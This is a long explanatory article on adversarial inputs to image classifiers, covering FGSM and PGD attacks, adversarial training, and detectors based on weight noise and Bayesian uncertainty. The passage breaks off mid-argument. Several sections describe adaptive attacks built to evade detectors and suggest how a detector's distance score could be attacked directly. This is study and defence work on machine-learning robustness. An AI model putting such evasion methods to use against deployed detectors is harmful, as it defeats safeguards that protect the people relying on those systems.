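# Detecting adversarial inputs with weight noise and model uncertainty, and combining detection with adversarial training

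## Adversarial inputs, adversarial training and measures of a model's uncertainty

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. The usual setting is image classification, where a neural network takes in the pixels of a picture and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of labels. For example, an attacker can change the pixel values of a panda photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a network that labelled the original "panda" will label the altered copy as some other animal, often with high confidence. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which also reported that images made to fool one network tend to fool others, even those with a different number of layers or different training data. The weakness is common enough that a recent paper is titled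 *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

Developers can defend a model by training it to answer altered inputs correctly, or by trying to detect those inputs and set them aside. One way to detect them is to add random noise to the network's weights and check whether the answer changes.

### How an attacker finds one

Write $x$ for a natural input, $y$ for its correct label and $\theta$ for the network's weights. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, within a limit:

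$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

The limit $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and the set of inputs within $\epsilon$ of $x$ is the "epsilon ball" around $x$. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives the perturbed input any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the network gives it the wrong label that the attacker chose in advance.

Researchers most often measure the size of a change by the largest shift in any single pixel, called the $L_\infty$ norm. A budget of 8 on the usual 0–255 scale lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 8 levels. Other measures are the straight-line distance ($L_2$) and the number of pixels changed ($L_0$). Attackers are given a budget because a small enough change should leave the true label the same. Real attackers don't have this limit. Someone writing malware only needs the program to keep working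 while it gets past the filter. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that the norm-bounded setting is highly limited but defend it because a model that fails there will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker. That argument supports negative results better than positive ones, since a defence that holds within the budget may still fail outside it.

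The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest attack. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived it from an observation about sums. Suppose one unit of a network computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, and the weights have average magnitude $m$. Shift each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, and the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$. With 10,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, the sum moves by 10, although no single input has moved by more than 0.01. Designers make modern networks behave in a nearly linear way because such networks are easier to train, so the same trick works on them. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for each pixel, the direction that makes matters worse, and FGSM spends the whole budget in that direction at once:

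$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

MNIST is a standard set of handwritten digits. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\epsilon = 0.25$, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. Its average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6%, so a rule that flags low-confidence answers would have missed most of them. Random noise of the same size is a much weaker attack, because its expected effect on any weighted sum is zero.

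One big step is the best move only where the loss is close to linear across the whole ball. Projected gradient descent (PGD) drops that assumption and takes many small steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which brings the result back inside the budget after each step (for $L_\infty$, it clips every pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value). The attack usually starts from a random point in the ball. It isn't guaranteed to find the worst point, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a few images and found that the peaks had nearly the same height. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do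 much better. This regularity is empirical and can break down when a defence distorts the gradients, which Carlini and others call gradient masking. An attack may then fail even though adversarial inputs still exist.

How robust a defence appears depends on the attack used to test it. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks on images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It classified 56.1% of images correctly under FGSM but 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. Carlini and colleagues note that FGSM was never meant as a strong test, and a defence tested only against FGSM has barely been tested.

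### Adversarial training

The same maximisation, placed inside the training objective, gives adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner half is the attack, which looks for the allowed change to each training input that most increases the current network's loss. The outer half is ordinary training on the altered inputs, which adjusts the weights to reduce the average of these worst-case losses. In practice, the training program takes a batch of images, alters them by running PGD against the current weights, and makes one weight update using the altered images and their correct labels. It runs a new attack for each batch because an attack computed on old weights works poorly against the current ones. With seven PGD steps per image, this takes roughly eight times the computation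 of normal training.

The outer step uses the gradient at the worst-case input. Danskin's theorem guarantees that this gradient gives the right direction for reducing the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the maximum is exact, but neither condition holds here. Mądry and colleagues still found that the worst-case loss fell steadily.

Earlier versions of adversarial training took less compute but were weaker. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean digits and on FGSM digits, which cut the error on FGSM digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's average confidence on the remaining errors was still 81.4%, an early sign that adversarial training does not by itself make a network's mistakes easy to spot. Mądry and colleagues later showed that, at large perturbation budgets, networks trained on FGSM inputs overfit to that attack and had no resistance to PGD. They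 also found that network size matters, as their smallest networks ended up giving every image the same label when trained against PGD.

Their large CIFAR-10 network, trained with a budget of 8, reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under attack (robust accuracy). The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training. These figures are from 2017, but the loss of clean accuracy is still a standard complaint about adversarial training. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists it as a limitation but counts adversarial training among the most promising defences, along with methods that mathematically certify a model's answers. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) write in *Attacking Bayes* that, at the usual budgets, only robustness from adversarial training has lasted.

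### What the attacker knows

FGSM and PGD both need the gradient, so they need the network's weights. An attack with access to the weights is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the network's answers, but can still estimate gradients from many queries. The attacker can also train a substitute network and craft adversarial inputs against it, because inputs that fool one network tend to fool others.

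A detector adds something else to know about. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish attackers by what they know of it:

- A zero-knowledge attacker has the classifier but is unaware that a detector exists.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is in place and how the defender trained it, but lacks its parameters.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the classifier and the detector, and can search for an input that gets past both.

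The first label, "zero-knowledge", has two meanings. In Carlini and Wagner's sense, the attacker may have every weight of the classifier but never tries to evade the detector. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field, the attacker also knows nothing substantial about the classifier and works by querying it. Readers therefore need to check which meaning applies when a detector is said to withstand "zero-knowledge" attacks.

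Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying that unaware attacker. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which a defender should assume that the attacker knows the full design, and may keep secret only something small and replaceable, such as a key. They therefore judge a defence by adaptive attacks, which are designed with that defence in mind. The principle still allows a defence to draw fresh random numbers for each input and keep them secret, as long as the attacker knows their distribution.

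### Uncertainty over the weights

Ordinary training ends with one value for each weight. The probabilities from such a network contain no information on whether a slightly different network, equally good on the training data, would have disagreed. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead. It starts from a prior distribution $p(w)$, which Bayes' rule and the training data $\mathcal{D}$ turn into a posterior $p(w \mid \mathcal{D})$, and its prediction is an average over that posterior:

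$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw$$

Nobody can compute this integral for a network of useful size. The practical substitute is to draw $M$ sets of weights, run the input through the network once with each, and average the $M$ lists of probabilities:

$$\bar p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_m)$$

Methods differ in where the draws come from. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is a slow sampling procedure that comes closest to the true posterior, but according to Feng and colleagues it is practical only up to a few hundred thousand weights. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution, often an independent bell curve for each weight. Monte Carlo dropout needs even less computation. Dropout switches off random units in the network during training, and Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing so at prediction time, so each pass uses a different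 subset of units. A deep ensemble is a set of networks, commonly five, trained from different random starting points, with each network serving as one draw. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, rank deep ensembles above the approximate Bayesian methods on most benchmarks. Their explanation is that dropout and the common variational methods sample only near a single solution, and so understate how much equally good networks can disagree.

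The weight draws make it possible to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Data uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty, comes from ambiguity in the input. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a handwritten mark that could be the digit 5 or the letter S, which more training would not resolve. Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from a lack of knowledge, so learning would reduce it. The paper's example is a person who has never studied mushrooms and has to say whether one is poisonous. This kind of uncertainty shows up as disagreement between weight draws.

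Entropy turns both into numbers. For a list of probabilities $p$ it is $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$, measured in nats. It is zero when one label has all the probability, and $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ when two labels share it equally. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, used it to split the uncertainty of a Bayesian network in two. For a classifier with $M$ draws the split is

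$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{expected entropy (data)}} + \underbrace{I(y; w)}_{\text{mutual information (model)}}$$

where $p_m$ is the list of probabilities from draw $m$. The identity itself is a classical result of information theory, as *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) points out. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) gives a helpful reading of the last term: it is the amount by which doubt about the label would shrink if one learned the model's parameters. Depeweg and colleagues also give a version with variances, in which the spread of the draws' mean predictions plays the part of the mutual information.

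Two draws and two labels are enough to see the split at work.

| First draw | Second draw | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

In the first row, both draws give even odds, as they might for the mark that could be a 5 or an S. In the second, each draw is nearly certain, but the two favor different classes. The averaged prediction is (0.5, 0.5) in both rows, so total entropy is the same, but mutual information is 0 in the first row and 0.637 in the second.

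The third row shows a weakness of mutual information. It is only 0.020, even though the draws favour different labels, because each draw makes a low-confidence prediction. Gillis and Trappenberg report this as a known criticism. They add that the split between data and model uncertainty is a modelling convention, since the same variation can count as either depending on the class of models one starts from. The last row is worrying for anyone building a detector, because every score in the table is low if an attacker finds an input on which all the draws agree on the same wrong label.

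### From a score to a decision

A detector computes a score for each input, such as mutual information, and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds. The area under this curve, the AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for a score with no information and 1 for a score that separates adversarial from clean inputs perfectly.

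AUROC is convenient for comparing scores, but it averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use. Suppose 10 of 10,000 inputs are adversarial, and a detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. It would catch 9 adversarial inputs and also flag about 500 clean ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to flagged inputs.

In selective classification, the model gives no answer when its uncertainty is above the threshold, and the input goes to a person or a slower system. NIST describes a commercial phishing-page detector that works this way. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that its image classifier had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without any of the optimisation described above. Selective classification is slightly easier than detecting adversarial inputs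 because it only has to hold back wrong answers. An altered input that the model still labels correctly can go through without harm.

That difference matters when a developer combines the two defences. Adversarial training lowers the worst loss inside the epsilon ball, and the better it works, the closer the network's output on $x + \delta$ comes to its output on $x$. A detector depends on a measurable difference between those outputs. If the training worked perfectly, this wouldn't matter, because there would be nothing left to detect within the budget. But the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues still gave the wrong label to 54.2% of attacked images, and a detector would have been useful for those.

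The mathematics doesn't rule out having both. The usual training loss depends on the probability of the correct label, while mutual information depends on how much the draws disagree. For example, the first two rows of the table have the same averaged prediction but very different mutual information. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether a network trained on adversarial inputs still shows that disagreement on the ones it gets wrong.

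## The case for detecting adversarial inputs by adding noise to the weights

The easiest way to get a set of networks that might disagree is to add small random numbers to the weights of one trained network. Each draw gives a slightly different network without retraining. Supporters of this defence expect the noisy copies to agree on a clean input and disagree on an adversarial one. An attack that can change the input only slightly has to push it across a decision boundary, the surface in input space where the network's top two labels tie, and many attacks stop soon after crossing it. Noise in the weights moves the boundary a little, which may change the label of an adversarial input just past it, while most clean inputs are far enough away to keep theirs.

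### A linear example

Take a model with two labels that answers A when the score $w \cdot x$ is positive and B when it is negative. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each weight. The score becomes

$$(w + \eta)\cdot x = w \cdot x + \sum_i \eta_i x_i, \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The sum on the right is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2 \sum_i x_i^2$, so the score's standard deviation is $\sigma\|x\|$. Call the distance of the original score from zero the margin, $m$. The label flips when the noise outweighs the margin, which happens with probability

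$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma\|x\|}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$.

If $\sigma\|x\| = 1$, the label of a clean input with a margin of 4 flips with a probability of about 0.00003, while the label of an adversarial input that has only just crossed the decision boundary, with a margin of 0.5, flips with a probability of about 0.31. If we run 20 noisy copies of the model and flag the input when any of them changes the label, we flag about 0.06% of such clean inputs and miss about 0.06% of such adversarial ones.

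By the same formula, an adversarial input pushed to a margin of 4 on the wrong side also flips with a probability of 0.00003, so the detector can't tell it from a clean input. In a linear model, the score moves in proportion to the size of the perturbation, so going from +4 to −4 takes a perturbation only about 1.8 times as large as going from +4 to −0.5. An attacker has no reason to use the larger perturbation unless they know about the detector and want to evade it.

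Something similar holds for deep networks. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, define the margin $\gamma$ as the gap between the correct label's logit and the largest other logit (logits are the raw class scores that a network turns into probabilities). Let $L_\theta$ bound how far the logits can move per unit of change in the weights. They prove that any weight change $\Delta\theta$ that flips the label must satisfy

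$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\, L_\theta \,\|\Delta\theta\|_2$$

If only the last layer changes, $L_\theta$ is the norm of the vector entering that layer, as in the linear example. The proof also applies when the label the network currently gives is wrong.

This supports half of the case for weight noise, since small enough noise cannot flip a high-margin answer. It doesn't guarantee that noise will flip a low-margin answer, because the bound concerns the worst possible weight change, and most random noise points in directions that barely affect the score. In the linear example with $n$ weights, the noise vector has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, but only its component along $x$, with a typical size of $\sigma$, changes the score.

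### Whether clean inputs are more stable

Small amounts of weight noise barely change accuracy on clean inputs. *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (2018) reports that adding Gaussian noise to the weights reduced accuracy from 84.0% to 83.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 96.2% on traffic signs, and left it at 99.3% on MNIST. This is indirect evidence that individual clean inputs keep their labels, because some labels can change while average accuracy stays the same.

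The paper also reports that the noise made networks significantly more robust. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018) reports no such gain for a trained CIFAR-10 network at several levels of Gaussian weight noise, and the network's accuracy under attack fell as the noise grew. A detector could work even if the second result is typical. In the linear example, the adversarial input with a margin of 0.5 returns to its correct label in 31% of the noisy copies. A majority vote would still be wrong, but that flip rate is enough for a detector to flag the input.

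The geometry is more complicated than this intuition suggests. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images and searched for the nearest boundary to each, then for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly. They conclude that boundaries lie close to clean images across large subspaces, and reject the older idea that adversarial inputs are isolated.

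If clean images also have boundaries nearby, closeness alone can't separate them from adversarial ones. A supporter of noise can reply that an attack searches for the few directions that lead to a nearby boundary, while random noise spreads over all directions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so 50 such directions would make up less than 2% of the space. An input that has just crossed a boundary is also much closer to it than a typical clean image is to its nearest boundary. Only measurements on real attacks can show how large the difference between clean and adversarial images is.

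### Counting label changes

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, made those measurements. They borrowed the idea of mutation testing from software engineering, where a tester makes small changes to a program and checks whether the test suite notices. Their "mutants" are altered copies of a trained network $f$. For a set $F$ of mutants, the label change rate of an input is the share of mutants that disagree with the original:

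$$\varsigma(x) = \frac{|\{f_i \in F : f_i(x) \ne f(x)\}|}{|F|}$$

Wang and colleagues made mutants in four ways. Gaussian fuzzing replaces a small share of the weights with fresh draws from a bell curve with the mean and spread of each weight's layer. This is rougher than adding noise, because the old values are lost. The other methods shuffle the weights of chosen neurons, swap neurons within a layer, or multiply a neuron's weights by −1. They discarded any mutant with less than 90% of the original network's accuracy and kept 500 for each setting.

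On CIFAR-10, Gaussian fuzzing of 0.5% of the weights changed the model's labels for clean images 2.9% of the time. The table gives the rates for other inputs, along with the AUROC for fuzzed weights and for an earlier detector from the same group. That detector, described in *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018), randomly changes the image instead of the weights.

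| Inputs | Label change rate | AUROC, fuzzed weights | AUROC, altered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool: steps to the nearest boundary | 45.8% | 0.979 | not reported |
| JSMA: changes a few pixels a lot | 41.7% | 0.974 | 0.875 |
| C&W: optimises for a small change | 26.6% | 0.921 | 0.839 |
| Ordinary mistakes, no attack | 25.3% | 0.915 | 0.915 |
| FGSM | 20.7% | 0.878 | 0.910 |
| FGSM on a substitute network | 13.8% | 0.837 | 0.925 |

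The network's answers were far less stable on every kind of misclassified image than on clean images, even when the mistake didn't come from an attack. Adding noise to the weights worked better than adding it to the image against JSMA and C&W, but worse against both versions of FGSM. Work on input noise continues, and *USAD* (2026) describes a detector that adds small Gaussian noise to an input and measures how much the network's internal features scatter.

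Wang and colleagues explain their results by how close inputs are to the decision boundary, and the CIFAR-10 figures mostly fit. DeepFool, which stops just past the boundary, produced the least stable inputs. The most stable adversarial inputs were those made on a substitute network, by an attack that does not search for the target network's boundary. The MNIST figures fit less well. With 5% of the weights fuzzed, C&W inputs changed label 25.9% of the time and FGSM inputs 55.0%, although C&W keeps its changes small and FGSM uses all of a large perturbation budget. The linear example cannot produce a rate above 50%, and although a network with ten labels can, distance to a single boundary then no longer fully describes an input's stability.

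To turn the rate into a decision, the detector draws mutants one at a time. After each one, it compares how likely the label changes so far would be if the true rate were just above the threshold or just below it. It stops once the evidence clearly favours one of the two rates. With Gaussian fuzzing, it needed about 122 mutants per input on CIFAR-10 and about 76 on MNIST. If the defender prepares the mutants in advance, a decision takes under a tenth of a second.

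The detector caught 85.5% of the wrong answers on CIFAR-10 but flagged 20.7% of clean images. On MNIST, it caught 94.9% of the wrong answers and flagged 9.2% of clean images. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but catches fewer attacks. The false alarm rate on CIFAR-10 would probably be too high for a developer who expects mostly clean traffic. Every attack in these tests targeted only the classifier, with no attempt to evade the detector.

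The choice of mutation also matters. *MuFF* (2025), a paper on mutation testing, compared 20 mutants of a single network for each type of mutation. On one test network, the mutants' disagreement rate was 0.28% with Gaussian fuzzing and 99.97% with neuron inversion. Wang and colleagues' accuracy filter should remove the worst mutants, but a label change rate still means little without knowing how the mutants were made.

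Layers also differ in how much their noise affects the answer. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Deep Neural Networks*, Wang, Liu and Chang (2019) added different amounts of noise to the weights of individual layers to find those where the label change rates of clean and adversarial images differed. They then used a few of those layers for detection. They tested the method on ImageNet photographs, using networks that stored each weight in 8 bits, as cheap chips often do. Their best detection rate was 88.00%, with about 5% false positives, for the compact network MobileNet. The attack was a universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools the network on many different images. Such a pattern is practical because attackers can reuse it, but it is not tailored to the image or the detector.

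### More noise for more confident answers

A fixed amount of noise misses adversarial inputs with large margins. *HASI* (Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021), short for hardware-accelerated stochastic inference, therefore uses more noise when the network is more confident. The system first runs the network without noise and records its list of probabilities. The confidence of that answer sets the noise level for a second run, in which the system randomly varies how many small weights it ignores in each part of the network. It then adds up the absolute differences between the two lists of probabilities. The system labels the input clean if the total is very small and adversarial if it is very large. Otherwise, it does another noisy run and averages the results.

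Matching the noise level to the confidence clearly separated the totals for clean images from those for adversarial images. With the noise fixed at 10%, the two sets of totals had almost the same distribution, and 90% noise didn't separate them clearly either.

The linear example cannot explain this success. If the noise grows in proportion to the margin, then $m / (\sigma\|x\|)$ is the same for every input of a given norm, and so is the probability of a flip. For HASI to work, a confident adversarial input has to be less stable than an equally confident clean one. Samavatian and colleagues attribute this difference to adversarial inputs sitting in small, low-density pockets of the input space, so that enough noise moves them out. Paiton and colleagues' findings are evidence against isolated pockets, which weakens the explanation but does not undermine the measurements.

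On ImageNet, HASI caught 86% of adversarial images for the VGG16 network and 88% for ResNet50, with 6% false positives. Feature squeezing, a detector that simplifies the image and checks whether the answer changes, caught 55% and 79%. The difference was largest for high-confidence attacks, including one on VGG16 where HASI caught 93% and feature squeezing caught 4%. HASI did worse than feature squeezing on some low-confidence attacks. When an attack changed only a few pixels, HASI caught 67% of the images and feature squeezing caught all of them. HASI's extra runs make a GPU up to 20 times slower, so the team designed a hardware accelerator that reduces the running time to between 1.6 and 2 times that of an unprotected network.

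Samavatian and colleagues also tried an attack that takes HASI into account. The attack searches for an image whose output probabilities resemble those of a clean image from the target class, and a parameter $\beta$ sets how much this resemblance matters. At low values of $\beta$, HASI still caught 99% or more. At the highest value, 0.1, it caught 81% for VGG16 and only 39% for ResNet50. In HASI's favour, the changes to those images were large enough for a person to see, at more than 40 units of $L_2$ distance compared with about 1.4 to 10 for the weaker settings. But the attack's objective, as they write it, doesn't average over noisy runs, which an attacker who knew how HASI works would probably do.

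### Comparing hidden layers

HASI and the label-change detectors add noise to a finished network. BATer, a detector from Li, Hsieh and colleagues' *Detecting Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Neural Network* (2021), instead uses a network trained with noise from the start. Variational inference gives each weight a bell curve with its own mean and spread, so the network has twice as many parameters as an ordinary one. It was slightly less accurate on clean images, scoring 92.3% against the ordinary network's 93.3% on CIFAR-10 and 61.5% against 65.1% on a 143-class subset of ImageNet.

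If the network labels an image "airplane", BATer checks whether the activity in the network's hidden layers resembles the activity that real airplanes cause, rather than whether the label changes. It runs the image through the network four times, sampling new weights each time, and collects the values of the neurons in a few chosen layers. For each layer, it measures the 1-Wasserstein distance between these values and those from training images of the predicted class. For two equally long lists of numbers, this distance is the average gap between the numbers after both lists are sorted and paired in order. A small logistic regression then uses the distances to classify the image as adversarial or not. In principle, this could detect adversarial inputs whose margin is too large for the weight noise to change their label.

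To argue that random weights help, Li and colleagues offer their Proposition 1. Let $\delta$ be the adversarial change, $w$ the random weights, $w_0$ their mean and $\mathcal{D}$ a distance between distributions. Then

$$\mathcal{D}\big(f(x+\delta, w),\, f(x, w)\big) \ge \mathcal{D}\big(f(x+\delta, w_0),\, f(x, w_0)\big)$$

The gap between the adversarial and the clean outputs is at least as large with random weights as with fixed ones. The proposition assumes that the distribution of the weights is symmetric about $w_0$, that $\mathcal{D}$ stays the same when both distributions shift by the same amount, and that the gradient of the output with respect to the input changes linearly with the weights. The proof also treats $\delta$ as small. Under these assumptions, $\delta$ moves the output by $a + b$, where $a$ is the shift at the mean weights and $b$ is random and symmetric about zero. The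 average size of $a + b$ is at least the size of $a$. For example, if $a = 1$ and $b$ is +2 or −2 with equal chance, the shift is 3 or −1, so its average size is 2.

This proof has a gap. It subtracts outputs that come from the same image and the same weight draw, but the Wasserstein distance compares whole distributions, using the pairing with the smallest average distance. For a single image the inequality still holds, because the Wasserstein distance is never smaller than the difference between the two means. It can fail for a population of images, which is how Li and colleagues state it. Suppose two images both give an output of 0, and $\delta$ moves one to +1 and the other to −1. With fixed weights the distance is 1. If the random weights add standard normal noise to every output, the distance drops to about 0.37, because the noise blurs the difference. Even where the inequality holds,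 a larger distance is useful only if the clean scores don't spread out just as much.

So the case for BATer has to rest on its experiments. Li and colleagues ran the same detector on Bayesian and ordinary networks under PGD attacks and computed the AUROC separately for each class. On CIFAR-10, it ranged from 0.915 to 0.995 with the Bayesian network and from 0.410 to 0.729 with the ordinary one. The difference was smaller on MNIST (0.929 to 1.000, against 0.874 to 0.967). On the ImageNet subset, the ordinary network's scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.85 and centred around 0.40. An AUROC of 0.10 is odd, since reversing the score would raise it to 0.90. Part of the difference may therefore arise because the detector fits the ordinary network poorly, not because that network's hidden layers lack information.

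BATer also had an advantage in these tests, because Li and colleagues chose its layers separately for each type of attack, while a real defender doesn't know which attack is coming. On CIFAR-10 they used late layers against PGD and early ones against C&W. High-confidence C&W attacks needed another selection, after which the AUROC was 0.983 or higher on all three datasets.

PGD inputs make the values of neurons in the hidden layers spread out more than clean inputs do. Li and colleagues' white-box attack, Restricted-PGD, reduces this spread in the last layers by penalizing differences between the class scores. They then limited BATer to those layers so that the attack could affect everything the detector used.

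| Data | Attack | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 0.971 | 81.3% | 88.1% | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Restricted-PGD | 0.893 | 0.2% | 32.1% | 60.6% |
| MNIST | PGD | 0.989 | 73.3% | 95.7% | 99.9% |
| MNIST | Restricted-PGD | 0.945 | 51.9% | 73.9% | 85.1% |
| ImageNet subset | PGD | 0.976 | 72.9% | 90.4% | 94.7% |
| ImageNet subset | Restricted-PGD | 0.915 | 22.1% | 60.7% | 78.5% |

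At a false positive rate of 1%, detection on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.3% to 0.2% under the attack. Li and colleagues describe the CIFAR-10 result as "not bad", which is reasonable if one looks only at the AUROC of 0.893. The attack also isn't the strongest possible. It targets a side effect of PGD and leaves out the Wasserstein distance, because Li and colleagues thought its gradient would be hard to get. But the distance is computed by sorting two lists and averaging the gaps, which has a gradient almost everywhere, so an attacker could try to minimise it directly.

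### Noise in training as well as at test time

Adding noise only at test time works with any trained network, but the defender has to choose the noise level by trial and error, and the result depends on how well that particular network tolerates noise. When the network is also trained with noise, it learns weights that give good answers on clean data despite the noise. The defender can then use more noise without losing as much accuracy.

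There is also a theoretical argument for training with noise. Yuan, Li and Kuruoglu (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification With Noise Injection in Neural Networks*, argue that it approximates Bayesian inference, so that disagreement between noisy runs is a proper estimate of model uncertainty. They call their method Monte Carlo Noise Injection. For a network with one hidden layer, activation function $\phi$ and Gaussian noise matrices $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, the output during training is

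$$\hat y = \phi\big(x(W_1 + Z_1) + b\big)(W_2 + Z_2)$$

and training minimises the usual loss plus a penalty on large weights, known as weight decay:

$$\ell(\hat y, y) + \lambda_1\|W_1\|^2 + \lambda_2\|W_2\|^2 + \lambda_3\|b\|^2$$

Their argument goes through Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. A Bayesian network with independent random weights turns into a Gaussian process as its layers become infinitely wide. Yuan and colleagues approximate such a process with a finite number of hidden units and fit it by variational inference. The objective there has two parts. One is the expected error on the data under random weights, and a training step with a fresh noise draw estimates exactly that. The other keeps the distribution of the weights close to the prior. For a single weight with mean $\mu$, standard deviation $s$ and a standard normal prior, it equals

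$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu^2 + s^2 - 1 - \ln s^2\big)$$

If $s$ is fixed, training can change only $\mu^2$, and a penalty on $\mu^2$ is weight decay. The two objectives therefore have the same form.

This works for a fixed noise level, but the developer has to choose the spread of the weights in advance rather than learning it from the data. Yuan and colleagues also have a version that learns the noise level $\alpha$, with each noisy weight equal to $w + \alpha\varepsilon$. The plain training loss has no $\ln s^2$ term to keep the noise from shrinking to zero, so they suggest adding a reward for large $\alpha$ where necessary. This version is further from the Bayesian derivation. In both versions, the network makes $T$ noisy runs at test time and uses the mean of their outputs as its prediction and the variance as its measure of uncertainty.

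They compared the method with Monte Carlo dropout, which several other detectors use as their source of uncertainty. On eight standard regression datasets, one version or the other had the lowest prediction error every time, and both beat dropout on six of the eight by a measure that also scores the stated uncertainty. For CIFAR-10 they used a small network:

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
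|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 72.05% | 0.0198 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 70.79% | 0.0187 |
| Noise injection, fixed level | 71.08% | 0.0192 |
| Noise injection, learned level | 71.19% | 0.0143 |

Calibration error is the average gap between how confident a network is and how often it is right. The learned version had the lowest error, but results varied by 0.003 to 0.005 between the five runs, so the evidence for an improvement is modest. Yuan and colleagues also tested selective prediction, in which the network answers only the inputs with the lowest variance. Its error rose as they let it answer more inputs, which is expected if high variance marks the inputs it is more likely to get wrong. It made fewer errors than dropout at most levels of coverage.

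None of these experiments includes an adversarial attack. The closest test added random Gaussian noise to a single picture of a ship. The ordinary network began calling it a truck at a noise level of 0.06, the networks with dropout or fixed noise at 0.07, and the network with learned noise at 0.1. The outputs of the noisy networks became more scattered as the noise in the picture increased. Random noise is a much weaker test than an attack of the same size. Other researchers have trained networks with both learnable noise and adversarial inputs, but to improve accuracy under attack rather than to detect attacks. Yuan and colleagues leave the combination of adversarial training with uncertainty-based detection to future work.

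## The case for detecting adversarial inputs by Bayesian uncertainty

Adding noise to a trained network's weights samples only weights close to the originals. A Bayesian detector instead samples weights from an approximation to the posterior, which in principle covers every weight setting that fits the training data. The argument for Bayesian detection depends on adversarial inputs being far from the training data, whereas the argument for weight noise depended on them being near a decision boundary.

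Natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. Researchers picture them as a thin curved sheet in that space, the data manifold. The argument then has three steps:

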